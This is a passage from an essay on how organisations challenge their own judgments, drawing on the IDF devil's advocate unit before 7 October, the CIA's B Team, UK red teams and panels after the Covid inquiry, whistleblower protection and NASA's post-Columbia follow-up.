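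Hanauer and Connell (2024) write in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists by the time of the Hamas attack. Its head still warned four times in September 2023 that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, according to the Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He wrote notes on 21 and 26 September, gave a speech at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th, and repeated the warning in a debate in front of the head of military intelligence on the 27th. He argued that Hamas had reason to act because its rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering and Israel was improving its relations with Saudi Arabia. He said that both notes went to senior decision-makers in the army and the government.

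This account comes from a letter he wrote two months after the attack, so he may have remembered his warnings as clearer than they were. But the notes were dated and many people received them, so an inquiry could easily check them. If he is right, someone did directly challenge the people who believed that Hamas wanted quiet.

He predicted a confrontation, not specifically an invasion, and by his own account he argued from regional politics. Sergeant V had argued from Hamas's plan and training. His argument explained why Hamas might attack and Sergeant V's showed how, but there is no sign that anyone combined them.

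Hanauer and Connell think the unit was too small to test Israel's many assessments, but they doubt that any number of staff would have persuaded the country's leaders. As far as they know, nobody senior asked for a sceptical look at the evidence on Gaza until the army's chief of staff did so in the early hours of 7 October.

The service was not hostile to the idea of internal criticism. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a history of the unit that won its writers an award for creative thinking from the head of military intelligence in 2022. The book concludes that the unit's effectiveness depended heavily on how much the intelligence chief trusted the unit's head. The chief may trust the unit least when it contradicts a belief he holds firmly, which makes the arrangement fragile. Officers could also discount the September notes because disagreeing was the writer's job.

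In October 2026, the army announced reforms that depend less on persuading anyone. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says*, it will prepare for what its enemies can do instead of what it thinks they intend. It has more than doubled the forces assigned to readiness and reserve roles, and will review its threat scenarios every six months. This should give some protection against another mistake about intentions, but it is expensive and still depends on judging capabilities correctly, which Israeli analysts failed to do when they dismissed Hamas's invasion plan.

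### When the critics are wrong

The 1973 war also surprised the CIA, whose director, William Colby, asked his staff to design an "automatic challenge" to agreed views. According to Marchio, the staff interviewed senior officials, most of whom opposed a permanent devil's advocate. Some thought that playing the role would push the advocate towards more and more extreme positions. The staff also noticed that the options managers found most acceptable were generally those "least likely to have a real impact". A compromise proposal reached Colby in February 1975, but Marchio found no record that he acted on it.

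The following year, under a new director, the CIA gave outsiders access to its secret evidence on the Soviet Union so they could compete with its analysts. Three "B Teams" examined Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The first two worked constructively with the agency's analysts. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote what Marchio calls a lengthy polemic, and someone soon leaked it.

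Pipes's team overestimated Soviet strength. According to Anne Cahn's history of the exercise, the team expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the true number. The team also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a new way of detecting submarines, but suggested that it might have done so in secret. American analysts later reasoned in much the same way about Iraq's missing weapons.

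The team had full access and did not work for the CIA, but officials had picked members known to see the Soviet threat as greater than the agency did, so any errors were likely to overstate it. Later reviews found that the agency's own estimates of Soviet forces had often been too high already, so moving them toward the team's view would have made them less accurate. A fairer test would have included another team that thought the agency was overstating the threat.

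### Britain's answer to its Covid-19 inquiry

Hallett recommended that the British government regularly use outside red teams to challenge its emergency plans. In January 2025 the government promised to strengthen its own red teams and tell departments more clearly when to use them. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* pointed out that the government did not mention bringing in outside teams.

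The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) set out a timetable that July for a red-team service. The Government Office for Science would run a pilot in autumn 2025 and have a broader service ready by autumn 2026, which the Cabinet Office and other departments could call on case by case. The bodies that need challenging would therefore decide when to be challenged, and the challengers would work for the same government.

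The government also rejected Hallett's proposal for an independent body, set up by law, to examine how well prepared the country was. It agreed that outside scrutiny would reduce the risk of groupthink, but chose instead to use expert panels, due to start work in April 2026. Each panel has a chair from outside government, reads planning documents and interviews officials. The government promised to publish each panel's conclusions and its own actions in response, except where security prevents this.

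The panels are a stronger safeguard than the red teams because the government has committed to answering them in public. But the Cabinet Office oversees the academy that convenes the panels, and a future government could abolish the panels without changing the law. Both schemes are too new for anyone to know whether ministers will act on unwelcome advice.

### Who can safely report a problem

An outside reviewer can do little if nobody inside will talk. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82 per cent of the cases where an employee exposed the fraud and was publicly identified, the employee reported being dismissed, forced out or given significantly different duties.

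American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect reports of dangerous incidents for the regulator. NASA removes names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. The system has produced a very large record of hazards, but its effect on safety is hard to measure because aviation has become safer for many other reasons.

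In 2020, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies whose employees made more use of internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. This suggests many reports can be a sign of a healthy company. But the reporting itself may not have led to fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits.

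### What inquiries achieve

Independent inquiries are best at establishing what happened. They can question witnesses and obtain documents that an organisation would rather keep private. Their recommendations are less reliable, because investigators know the outcome and seldom have evidence that their remedies would have prevented it.

Nobody has a dependable figure for how often governments carry out such recommendations. In 2017 the Institute for Government, a British think tank, counted 68 public inquiries since 1990 and found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six. A minister can accept a recommendation at little risk if no one later checks whether it was carried out.

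The UK Covid-19 inquiry has tried to keep its recommendations from being ignored. Its chair, Heather Hallett, gave governments six months to respond to her first report, and the UK Government tracks its commitments on a dashboard. By July 2025, the Cabinet Office had marked two of her ten recommendations as closed, but this was the government's assessment of its own work. NASA had also listed the O-ring problem as closed just before Challenger's last launch, when an O-ring seal failed and the shuttle was destroyed.

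NASA faced a tougher check after Columbia. The accident board gave it 15 recommendations to carry out before flying again, and an outside task group assessed the results. In 2005 the group concluded that NASA had fully met only 12. One of the other three concerned foam. NASA launched Discovery that July anyway. The fuel tank shed another large piece of foam, which missed the shuttle, and NASA then stopped shuttle flights for a year.

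After Columbia, the shuttles made 22 flights without another loss. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be about 68 per cent.

### Effective challenge and ritual

Critics need access to the evidence and to the people who will decide. Israel's devil's advocate had plenty of access to the decision-makers, but that was not enough. Critics also need independence, which working for a different organisation does not guarantee. Pipes's team was outside the CIA, but its members were chosen for their opinions. It would be safer if someone with no stake in the answer chose the critics, and if the critics' careers did not depend on pleasing the people they criticise.

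A duty to answer critics is the condition organisations most often leave out. Without it, a decision-maker can hear four warnings in a week and carry on. If decision-makers have to reply in writing, they must say which part of the argument is wrong, and others can check the reply. This need not give critics a veto, which would have been dangerous for Pipes's team to have.

The duty would become a formality if it applied to everything. The proposal that reached Colby in 1975 sensibly limited devil's advocates to assessments that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or very damaging if wrong. For those where an error would be most damaging, Colby would also have received a written report.

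No experiment has compared organisations that meet these conditions with organisations that don't, so the evidence for them comes from a few case histories, mostly of failures. But the duty to answer, at least, could plausibly help. If the water company had required its planners to reply in writing to any safety concern about a well before signing a contract for it, the chemist could have sent them one line about nitrate, and they would have had to open her file to answer it.
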